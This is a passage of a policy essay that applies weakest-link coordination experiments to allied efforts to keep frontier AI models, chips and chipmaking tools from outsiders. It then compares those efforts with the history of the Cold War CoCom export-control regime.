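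Communication is the best-supported way to improve coordination. In a Vienna experiment, pledges tripled the success rate under the weakest-link rule when the threshold was known. When the threshold was uncertain, pledges raised the rate by only 13 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for that gain was weak. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-person game in which two-way messages eliminated coordination failure, while one-way messages left much of it. Even a message saying only "I intend to play" and a number helped larger groups in the minimum-effort game.

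Charging people to take part can work even better. Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned nine places in the median game to 18 people before each round. According to Crawford's 1997 paper, all eight groups bid the price so high that they could recover it only at the best equilibrium, and they reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Without an auction, all six groups had fallen short of it. The auction selected the most optimistic players, and each could also infer from the high price that the others meant to aim high. These groups played under the median rule, but Devetag and Ortmann report that fixed entry fees have also overcome coordination failure. A costly commitment on joining, such as expensive security upgrades, might send a similar signal among allies.

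Starting small can also help a group coordinate. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Weber in which small groups that had learned to coordinate could add members one at a time and keep their effort high, if trust had built up slowly and newcomers knew the group's history. An earlier attempt to enlarge successful groups had less encouraging results.

Brandts and Cooper found, in a game with five effort levels, that groups are more likely to reach the best outcome when the reward for it is higher. The Texas students' effort collapsed when it became costly again, which suggests that cooperation may not last after support ends, at least in large groups that can't talk.

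The effect of leadership is harder to isolate. Clark and Sefton, whose work is also in the survey, looked at the first round of a two-person game, before either player had seen the other's choices. Of the players who would keep the same partner, 60% chose the risky, cooperative option, compared with 30% of those who would change partners. This suggests that people will take a risk to set an example if the same partner will be there to follow it.

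Expulsion is a harsher remedy, which Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) studied in *Excludability* as a way to discipline work teams under several rules, including the weakest link. An experimenter can exclude an expelled player's effort from the minimum. But if the allies expelled a supplier state, it would keep its chip firms and could still sell to outsiders, so its carelessness could do as much harm as before.

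### From students to states

The allies have some advantages over the Texas students. There are fewer of them, and their officials can talk with the same partners for as long as they like, year after year. But they have far fewer chances to learn by trial and error. The fixed pairs in Texas took up to seven rounds to reach the highest level. If governments revised their export controls every two years, the seventh round would come twelve years after the first.

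The students also learned the true minimum after every round, whereas a government may not discover an ally's leak for years, if ever. Carelessness that nobody notices can't prompt other members to cut back, but they may keep paying for precautions that no longer protect anyone. They also can't tell whether a partner is keeping its pledge, and suspicion alone may make them cut back.

Unequal interests limit these lessons most, because the Texas and Vienna experiments gave every player the same payoffs. Carlsson and colleagues note that unequal players might need some system of transfers even without uncertainty. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) tested groups with one member who valued the prize highly and two who valued it less. Under the weakest-link rule, there was almost no free riding, and both types of member made similar efforts,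 at the best equilibrium for their group. Competition with a rival group may have helped them reach it.

That result is encouraging for A, B and C, but only up to a carefulness of 2. The Vienna pledges worked because a player who expected the others to give 15 tokens wanted to give 15 as well, but C wouldn't want to match a pledge above 2.

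## Which AI leaks follow the weakest-link rule

C holds A and B down to a carefulness of 2 only if one ally's lapse undoes the others' care. That depends on what leaks, particularly on whether a second leak gives an outsider anything the first did not.

Outsiders have six main routes to a frontier capability:

| Route | What the outsider gets | Is one leak enough? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
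| Stolen weights | The whole model | Yes | Weakest link |
| Diverted chips | A limited amount of compute | No | Sum |
| Rented compute | The use of chips while the rental lasts | No | Sum |
| Chipmaking tools and servicing | Capacity to make chips | Only if it fills the last gap | Mixed |
| Distillation | Training data from a model's answers | Seldom | Weaker link |
| Published weights | The whole model, free to anyone | Yes | Weakest link, counting states outside the group |

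### Stolen weights

A second stolen copy of a model's weights is no use to a thief who already has one. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't take the stolen copy back. This argument rests more on how computer files work than on any record of thefts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as open questions how developers could secure their weights and their "algorithmic secrets" (their unpublished training methods). These secrets leak in the same way as weights, since a rival gains nothing by learning a method twice.

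Suppose developers keep the same weights at four sites in different allied countries. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that thieves succeed at site *i* within a year. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance that the weights get out somewhere is

total risk = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the sites. With yearly risks of 1%, 1%, 1% and 20%, the total is 22.4%. Halving the risk at all three careful sites lowers it only to 21.2%, while halving it at the careless site lowers it to 12.7%.

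This is not quite the weakest-link rule, because when risks are small the formula gives nearly the same answer as adding them up, which here would give 23%. Taking one percentage point off the careless site's risk lowers the total by 0.97 points, not much more than the 0.78 from taking one off a careful site's risk. The careless site matters most because it has 20 points to remove and its first precautions are probably cheap, while the careful sites have already taken the cheap ones.

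The weakest-link rule holds exactly if the attacker can compare the sites and picks the weakest. The total risk is then the largest of the four, 20%. Halving that risk cuts the total to 10%, while halving the other three doesn't change it. A capable intelligence service presumably chooses its targets, but it can't see every site's defences clearly and may try more than one. For model weights, the true risk probably lies between the results of the two formulas, and under either formula the weakest site is the one to secure first.

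More sites also mean more risk. If thefts are independent, even a fifth site as careful as the best of the four would raise the total risk of theft from 22.4% to 23.2%. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that data centres may attract more attention from adversaries as AI infrastructure expands.

Varian adds an attacker to his model of system reliability, so the chance that a system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by the value it puts on winning. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter it. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces attack. Varian's model has one defender, but extending it to four sites suggests that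 an attacker might give up on three and keep trying at the fourth, where the host cares least about containment or finds security most expensive. More capable AI models are also more valuable to steal, so security that deterred thieves last year may not deter them this year.

### How one ally's lapse discourages the others

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this kind of shared risk in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as their main example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. A bomb can destroy a plane only once, so an airline gains less from screening its own bags as the danger from other airlines' bags grows.

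The same reasoning applies to weights held at several sites. In another invented example, three allies each face a 20% yearly chance of theft, and each loses 100 if the weights get out anywhere. An upgrade removes the risk at one site. If the other two allies have already upgraded, an upgrade saves its owner 20 on average. If one of them hasn't, the saving is 16, because there is a one-in-five chance that the weights will get out anyway. If neither has, the saving is 12.8.

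Now suppose the upgrades cost 13, 15 and 18. If all three allies upgrade, none of them regrets it. If none has upgraded, no ally wants to go first, because even the cheapest upgrade costs 13 and saves only 12.8. Without any upgrades, each ally bears an expected loss of 48.8 a year.

A subsidy of just over 0.2 to the first ally would change this. Once it upgrades, the second can save 16 by spending 15, and then the third can save 20 by spending 18. Heal and Kunreuther call this "tipping". It works because every ally wants to upgrade once the others have. If the third ally's upgrade cost 25, that ally would refuse even after the other two had upgraded, and the group would have the same problem with it as with C.

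Tipping gets more expensive if the attacker always attacks the least protected site. An upgrade then saves its owner nothing while any other site remains unprotected. The group would have to pay almost the full cost of the first two upgrades, or persuade all three allies to upgrade together.

Varian considers using liability to get the right effort from each party. Under the weakest-link rule, this works if a party pays for the others' losses only when its own care fell below a set standard (a negligence rule). Making one party pay for any failure doesn't work, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful itself. If the negligence standard were 6.67, the joint optimum for A, B and C, dropping back to 2 would save C 10.9 but cost it 84 in payments to A and B. C would therefore keep to the standard, but it would end up with −8.9, so it would have no reason to accept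 the rule. This matters because a sovereign ally has to agree to liability, whereas a court can impose it on a company.

### Diverted chips

A frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so stopping half of a smuggled shipment halves the extra compute the developer gains.

Estimates of the smuggling measure different things, but they all point to a large trade. US prosecutors have broken up one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China's customs records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how customs offices classify goods could explain part of this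 gap, so it suggests smuggling but doesn't establish the amount. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much larger total, with data showing that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

A single company can account for a noticeable share of leaked chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China under the licences the US government has allowed since December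 2025.

Smugglers can change their routes, which brings back some of the weakest-link problem. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traces restricted chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, and finds that buyers exploit gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. If one country could pass on all the chips Chinese developers want, closing the other routes would achieve nothing.

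No single route seems to have that much capacity. Grunewald reports that one Bangkok firm received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre power in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total, so the order was too large to look like ordinary local demand. Chinese developers also combine smuggled chips with rented chips abroad, licensed purchases and Huawei's chips, which they would be unlikely to do if one source were enough. The sum rule therefore fits chips better than the minimum rule does. However, because some chips are rerouted, tightening controls in one country reduces the total by less than the amount that used to pass through it.

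### Rented compute

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in another country. Megaspeed rented its servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald notes that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

Rented compute adds up just as smuggled compute does, and the amounts are larger than in most smuggling cases. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign compute China can rent at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

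The allies can reverse this kind of leak, unlike a theft of weights. If a landlord ends the contract, the tenant loses the chips, though it keeps whatever it has trained on them. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule that it said would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned operators.

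None of those five countries is Britain or a supplier state, so the least careful participant may be a customer of the group, with no say in its rules and less reason to share its fears.

Each leak of compute adds to the total, so partial control is worth having, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule a crackdown that left some smuggling would gain the allies nothing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to the H200 licences, would widen the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would have half as much compute as they otherwise would. This roughly matches Grunewald's estimate that almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented.

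### Chipmaking tools and servicing

An outsider that can't get enough chips may try to make them. A chip factory needs many kinds of machine but only one willing seller of each, so the least careful supplier of a machine decides whether the factory gets it. Withholding one essential kind is enough to stop the factory. Containment is thus the *maximum*, across kinds of machine, of the *minimum* among the suppliers of each kind.

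Suppose three allied states have firms that make machines for etching patterns into silicon. If two states block sales to a chip factory and the third allows them, the factory can etch. But if the Dutch government withholds ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, the factory can't print the finest layers, so the sale of etching machines does less harm. If the Netherlands instead allowed the sale of ASML's machines, the other allies could make up for it only by agreeing to withhold some other machine the factory needs.

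The outsider can weaken this protection by using older machines at a higher cost or by developing its own. China is doing both, but it remains far behind in output. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, based on the performance of each chip and the number produced. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important ways to expand. Their estimate reflects the combined effect of all the allies' controls, so it doesn't show how much damage one supplier's lapse would do.

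Servicing is closer to the sum rule. A machine that an ally sold years ago produces more chips for each month that someone supplies parts and repairs, so ending service on only some machines still reduces output. The same is true of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry that accepts an order from a disguised customer gives that customer only part of its capacity, and only until the order ends. The November rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

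### Copying a model from its outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The copier collects these answers by sending the stronger model a large number of questions, so it never needs that model's weights.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and have spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern.

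Distillation partly follows the sum rule, because a copier with twice as many good answers usually has better training data, and it can combine answers from several models to take what each does best. But several cloud companies and resellers may offer access to the same model, so a copier blocked by one can move to another. A single careless provider could then supply most of what the others refuse. The other providers' care still slows the copier down, so preventing distillation looks like a weaker-link good. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and allied governments to share information about suspicious use.

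Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from copying American models. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington exaggerates the importance of distillation. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and concludes that ending the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. The agencies infer distillation's importance largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies value it but weaker evidence of how their models would have performed without it.

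Fedasiuk also argues that no one can enforce a ban on distillation by technical means, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Allies could close this route completely only by limiting who may use the model at all, which would lose them much more business than blocking suspicious accounts.

### Published weights

A developer only has to publish its weights once to give everyone what a thief would otherwise have to steal. That includes people who could never have carried out the theft, such as a small criminal gang. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public.

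Here the weakest link can be any state where someone can build such a model, including states outside the group. Even if all the allies kept their own models secret, a Chinese company could still publish one with the same dangerous capability. Gomes similarly argues that restrictions in one country are unlikely to contain models that anyone can copy across borders.

The weakest link could also be the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee worries that American businesses have come to depend on cheap Chinese open-weight models, and its first group of recommendations is for building an American alternative. An open-weight model good enough to win those customers back might be harmless, but if it had a dangerous capability, releasing it would undo the other allies' precautions as thoroughly as a theft would.

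Gomes objects to restriction for another reason. Many countries have no computers suited to training large models, and downloading one is one of the few ways they can have an AI system under their own control. If the allies withhold their models, he expects these users to turn to unsupervised channels and to suppliers outside Western rules. The allies would then have less influence over those users and know less about what they were doing.

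### When outsiders catch up anyway

The main objection to containment is that outsiders may not need a leak to get a capable model. Chinese developers already publish models that the House Homeland Security Committee describes as near the frontier. Open models trail the frontier by about four months on cyber tasks, so even if every ally prevented every leak, containment may delay outsiders by only that long.

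Allies that expect outsiders to catch up soon also have less reason to be careful, even if they agree about the danger. Suppose the benefits of 12, 6 and 2 for A, B and C were based on containment keeping a capability from outsiders for a year. If outsiders catch up in four months and the benefit is proportional to time, each member's benefit falls by two thirds while its costs stay the same. The level of care in the best equilibrium drops from 2 to 0.67, and the total payoff drops from 34 to 3.8.

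But a secret that only matters for a few months is also easier to protect, because allies don't need security that will hold for decades. The four sites with a total theft risk of 22.4% a year have a risk of only about 8% over four months, if the risk is spread evenly over the year.

China's shortage of compute suggests that the lead could be longer than four months. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling equipment on its buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were running. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000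 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China's domestic chip supply also looks small at the national level. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about three quarters of an H100's performance. That is equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, compared with roughly 1.1 million for Colossus 2 alone. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the overall gap. Nanos and his co-authors report 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled Nvidia chips, which would draw about five times as much power as Horinger's AI buildings can supply. China's weakness in domestic compute is therefore a reason to expect chip controls to matter, but it doesn't show that they have already worked.

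Press forecasts after the American measures of November 2026 were similar. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post based on press reports, put the earlier lag at three to six months. Testing these expectations will take several more model releases.

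A delay of some months is valuable if the allies can use it. Each new model starts a new delay, so allies that kept every model from rivals for six months would stay six months ahead as long as they kept making progress. How much they can do with that lead depends on the danger. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to develop than to defend against, so six months might be enough to repair a hospital's software but not to prepare the hospital for a new pathogen.

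Chip controls can also limit what outsiders do with a model after they catch up. The controls would do little against a gang, because a break-in as cheap as those in AISI's test needs hardly any compute. A hostile government would need far more compute to run a great many copies at once or use them to develop a stronger model. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over how much a compute lead matters. A lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems become able to build their own successors, but it would be worth much less if they only speed up research gradually.

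Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that denying chips to China will make it self-sufficient sooner. Rhodium Group's scenarios give an idea of how large that effect would have to be. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
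|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, the US lead is larger under strict controls. But if the controls caused production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the United States would lead by a factor of 5 in 2030 under either policy. The controls would have widened the US lead in the years before 2030, but they would also have given China a chip industry that no ally could cut off.

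## How CoCom set its rules and lost its discipline

For more than 40 years, CoCom's members tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union through a committee that had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the founders ever wrote their agreement down. Seven states began operating the system in January 1950: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17.

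The informality suited governments that didn't want to defend the embargo in public. West German officials told the Office, a research agency of the US Congress, that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. They said parliaments would then have to debate the embargo openly, and some member countries, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it.

### Lists, exceptions and national licences

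CoCom kept three lists of goods. The lists for weapons and nuclear materials caused little argument. The third list covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines, and sorted them into three grades. Members agreed not to sell first-grade goods to communist states without permission, and to sell second-grade goods only in fixed quantities. They could sell third-grade goods freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to the committee.

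A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week in Paris and could approve one only if they all agreed. A government that failed to get approval could declare a "national interest" and allow the sale anyway, but governments did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

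CoCom needed every member's consent to add an item to its control list, remove one or grant an exception. The least strict member could therefore block new controls, and the strictest could keep existing ones in place. But no decision was legally binding, so a member that cared enough could ignore it.

Each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own smugglers. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States also controlled re-exports. For example, a French firm that had bought American equipment needed Washington's permission to resell it abroad.

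### The China dispute of 1957

During the Korean War, the members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union and set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to run them. Diplomats called this gap the "China differential". By the mid-1950s Britain, Japan, France and West Germany wanted to end it. *Trade with China* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gave the British view that it was "farcical" to ban sales to China of goods that Russia could buy.

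John Foster Dulles told President Eisenhower in December 1955 that Britain intended to act alone the following month, according to the State Department's *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President*. Dulles thought American pressure might get "halfhearted compliance" from one or two countries, but that the system would fail if any major producer refused. To keep the allies together, he recommended negotiating weaker controls on China, though never weaker than those on the Soviet bloc.

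The formal differential survived for another year and a half, while members sold more and more through exceptions. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes one procedure that required a member to consult the others and justify a sale beforehand, and another, for a smaller set of goods, that required it only to notify them afterwards. Members used the notification procedure most freely in the second half of 1956. Exceptions reached $79 million that year, and China's recorded imports from ChinCom countries rose from $110 million to $202 million. In January 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

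In May, France proposed phasing out the differential within a year. The United States offered to lift controls on many items if the others would tighten them on the rest. On 23 May it joined a majority in backing a compromise, which Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected. A week later, according to Hansard, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc, and said he expected most members to follow. Time reported that Norway did so at once, and the differential was gone by the end of the year.

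Britain suffered little for its defection. Harold Macmillan wrote that June, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, that he was happy the dispute had not "stirred up much trouble" in Congress or the press. Eisenhower had already said publicly that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential.

The United States nevertheless kept its own total embargo on China. The CIA thought this denied China very few goods, because other countries sold virtually everything that America made. The embargo mainly closed the American market to Chinese exports and stopped Chinese Americans from sending money home. The agency put the cost to China at about $75 million a year.

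### Exceptions during détente

In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, exceptions became routine. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these figures for the whole of CoCom:

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

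The remaining requests were still pending at the end of the year, or the applicants had withdrawn them. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that there were thousands of exceptions annually, which is too high for these years. But the value of the approved sales grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation.

Approved exceptions broke no rule, but each one lowered the members' common level of care, and the United States took part as eagerly as any other member. Its firms received almost half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1978. Computers were probably the main reason. They made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. The United States valued the embargo more than its allies did, but it also had the most computer sales to lose. Ally A was in a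 similar position in the three-ally example when its cost factor rose to 8 and it became the weakest link.

The United States was also the main obstacle to other members' requests for exceptions. It objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom refused in 1977, and it regularly missed the committee's 18-day deadline for decisions. Some Europeans suspected it of stalling European sales to help American firms. The Office found no proof of this and thought the slow American review process might explain the delays, but the suspicion still made cooperation harder.

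In the best-known American sale of the period, Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno say the machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what appears to be the same sale without naming the firm.

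The US Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar grinding machines in 1961. In 1972, an interdepartmental committee unanimously recommended refusing licences, although it had evidence that foreign firms made comparable machines. Its advice reached the White House just before President Nixon visited Moscow, and he did not adopt it. After Nixon returned, Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, who watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them equivalent. The Defense Department then dropped its objection, and Commerce granted the licences four months after the committee advised against them. The officials knew that the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings.

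Lind and Mastanduno treat the sale as a CoCom exception. But GAO notes that recent attempts to control such machines through CoCom had failed, so Washington may not have needed an exception. Washington gave up a control that had lasted 11 years because Switzerland, which wasn't a CoCom member, was prepared to sell such machines. According to GAO, the Defense Department never considered whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling them.

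### Hidden violations and uneven policing

Unlike exceptions, covert violations mostly left no records. American executives told the Office of Technology Assessment that French, Japanese and West German firms regularly evaded the rules, sometimes with their governments' help. The executives' evidence was usually circumstantial. French officials denied the charge and accused others, especially Britain. US officials had documents on violations by member governments, but treated them as too sensitive to release.

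An openly granted exception could hide a violation. In March 1972 Nixon lifted American objections to other members selling Poland the technology to make integrated circuits, against the advice of the Defense and Commerce departments. GAO calls the resulting sale the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc. Soon afterwards, an American executive who had toured Polish factories reported seeing equipment that looked identical to American machines except for the label. Reselling American machines without permission would have broken US law. Officials never confirmed that the foreign supplier had done so, because the Poles kept a visiting US team away from much of the equipment.

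American businessmen often cited the sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland as an example of allied laxity, and said US controls would have forbidden it. GAO doesn't name the country that won the Polish contract, but if it was France, the American president had approved the sale.

Some leaks were oversights rather than exceptions or deliberate violations. In 1970 the United States licensed the export of five oil-exploration systems to the Soviet Union without noticing that they contained array processors, which could also help hunt submarines. GAO found that the government didn't add these processors to its control list until more than ten years after they were first developed. A reviewer in Paris who relied on American expertise would have missed the danger too.

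The breadth of the controls also made them harder to enforce. Lind and Mastanduno argue that embargoes tend to expand, which strains enforcement and encourages defection. In CoCom's first three decades, however, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to a peak of 285 in January 1952, then fell to 118 in July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. The expansion they describe came mostly later, as Washington sought to control a broader range of technology. A 1976 Pentagon report recommended restricting design and manufacturing know-how as well as products. The Pentagon then drew up its own list covering fifteen broad areas of technology, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 the United States pressed its allies for tighter limits on personal computers.

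Other members objected that they had no legal power to stop the sale of know-how. They also resented American attempts to use the embargo to punish Soviet conduct, which led to an open crisis over a gas pipeline in 1982. But the United States usually let individual evasions pass. Galeev and Sastry found only one that drew a strong American response, the sale of Japanese and Norwegian equipment for milling submarine propellers.

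### What the leaks cost

In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75% of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* gives a similar figure for the two main services, about 70% of the most significant items. Both figures are shares of what the Soviet Union acquired, so they don't measure how much it acquired or how much it benefited.

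They are also weak evidence of which allies were careless. McMahon's figure included material the services collected openly as well as what they stole from firms in America and abroad. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) cites an estimate that 60% of the scientific and technical material obtained by Soviet espionage came from the United States. A country can license exports strictly and still guard its laboratories poorly. The United States had the strictest export rules of any member but was the spies' largest source, presumably because it had the most worth stealing.

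Estimates of the American lead differ widely. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a lead of about two to five years in electronics. They also cite the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) for the estimate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If that lead had shrunk steadily, it would have been about nine years in 1978, roughly twice Mountain's upper figure.

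The CIA's estimates were different again. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at anywhere from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. A 1986 report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things, since a laboratory can make a few good chips for missiles years before a factory can make millions. The Pentagon also had a stake in its figures because it wanted stricter controls.

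None of these estimates isolates the effect of CoCom. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the 1986 report listed export controls as only "possibly" a cause of the gap and put more blame on Soviet production and management. Merton also cites a 1975 survey which found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying their drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Installing new technology could make factory managers miss their quotas. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

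Levin and colleagues point out that the technology gap persisted when the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and when it tightened them about ten years later. This suggests that the controls weren't the gap's main cause, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, calls Western technology "a major factor" in Soviet advances in computers and microelectronics, so the Soviet Union must have absorbed some of it. Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

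Soviet firms were poor at using foreign technology, which limited the damage from CoCom's leaks. The allies can't expect the same protection for AI. Lind and Mastanduno find that Chinese firms are far better at using it than Soviet firms were, and a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model without learning how to build it.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members disbanded it in 1994. Two years later many of them helped found a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 participants include Russia, India and South Africa, but not China.

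Wassenaar keeps a common list of weapons and sensitive civilian technology, and its members exchange information about what they export. But it names no target country, and each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. For example, ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines are on the list, but the arrangement doesn't oblige the Netherlands to withhold them from China. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the shared information for intelligence. The United States has therefore built its controls on China outside Wassenaar, mostly by acting alone or negotiating with a few allies at a time.

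### Did members match the least careful?

The China dispute fits the weakest-link model well. Dulles's warning about a single major producer is in effect the weakest-link rule. When Britain couldn't get the unanimous vote it needed, it announced the level of control it was willing to keep, and others lowered theirs to match. Britain lowered its controls only to the Soviet-bloc level, just as C would drop from an agreed 6.67 to 2 but no lower.

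In 1979 French, West German and Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that their countries would restrict military exports even without CoCom. If so, part of CoCom's apparent success, like that of the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, came from members agreeing to do what they mostly wanted to do anyway. But the officials expected controls on civilian technology to weaken without CoCom, so it probably made some difference there.

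American policy towards China doesn't fit the model. In the model, A never stays above the group's minimum, because its extra care protects nobody. The United States kept its embargo after 1957 even though its intelligence agency said that China could buy the same goods elsewhere. The United States still gained something, since the embargo reduced China's export earnings whatever Britain did, and some American politicians may have valued the gesture for itself.

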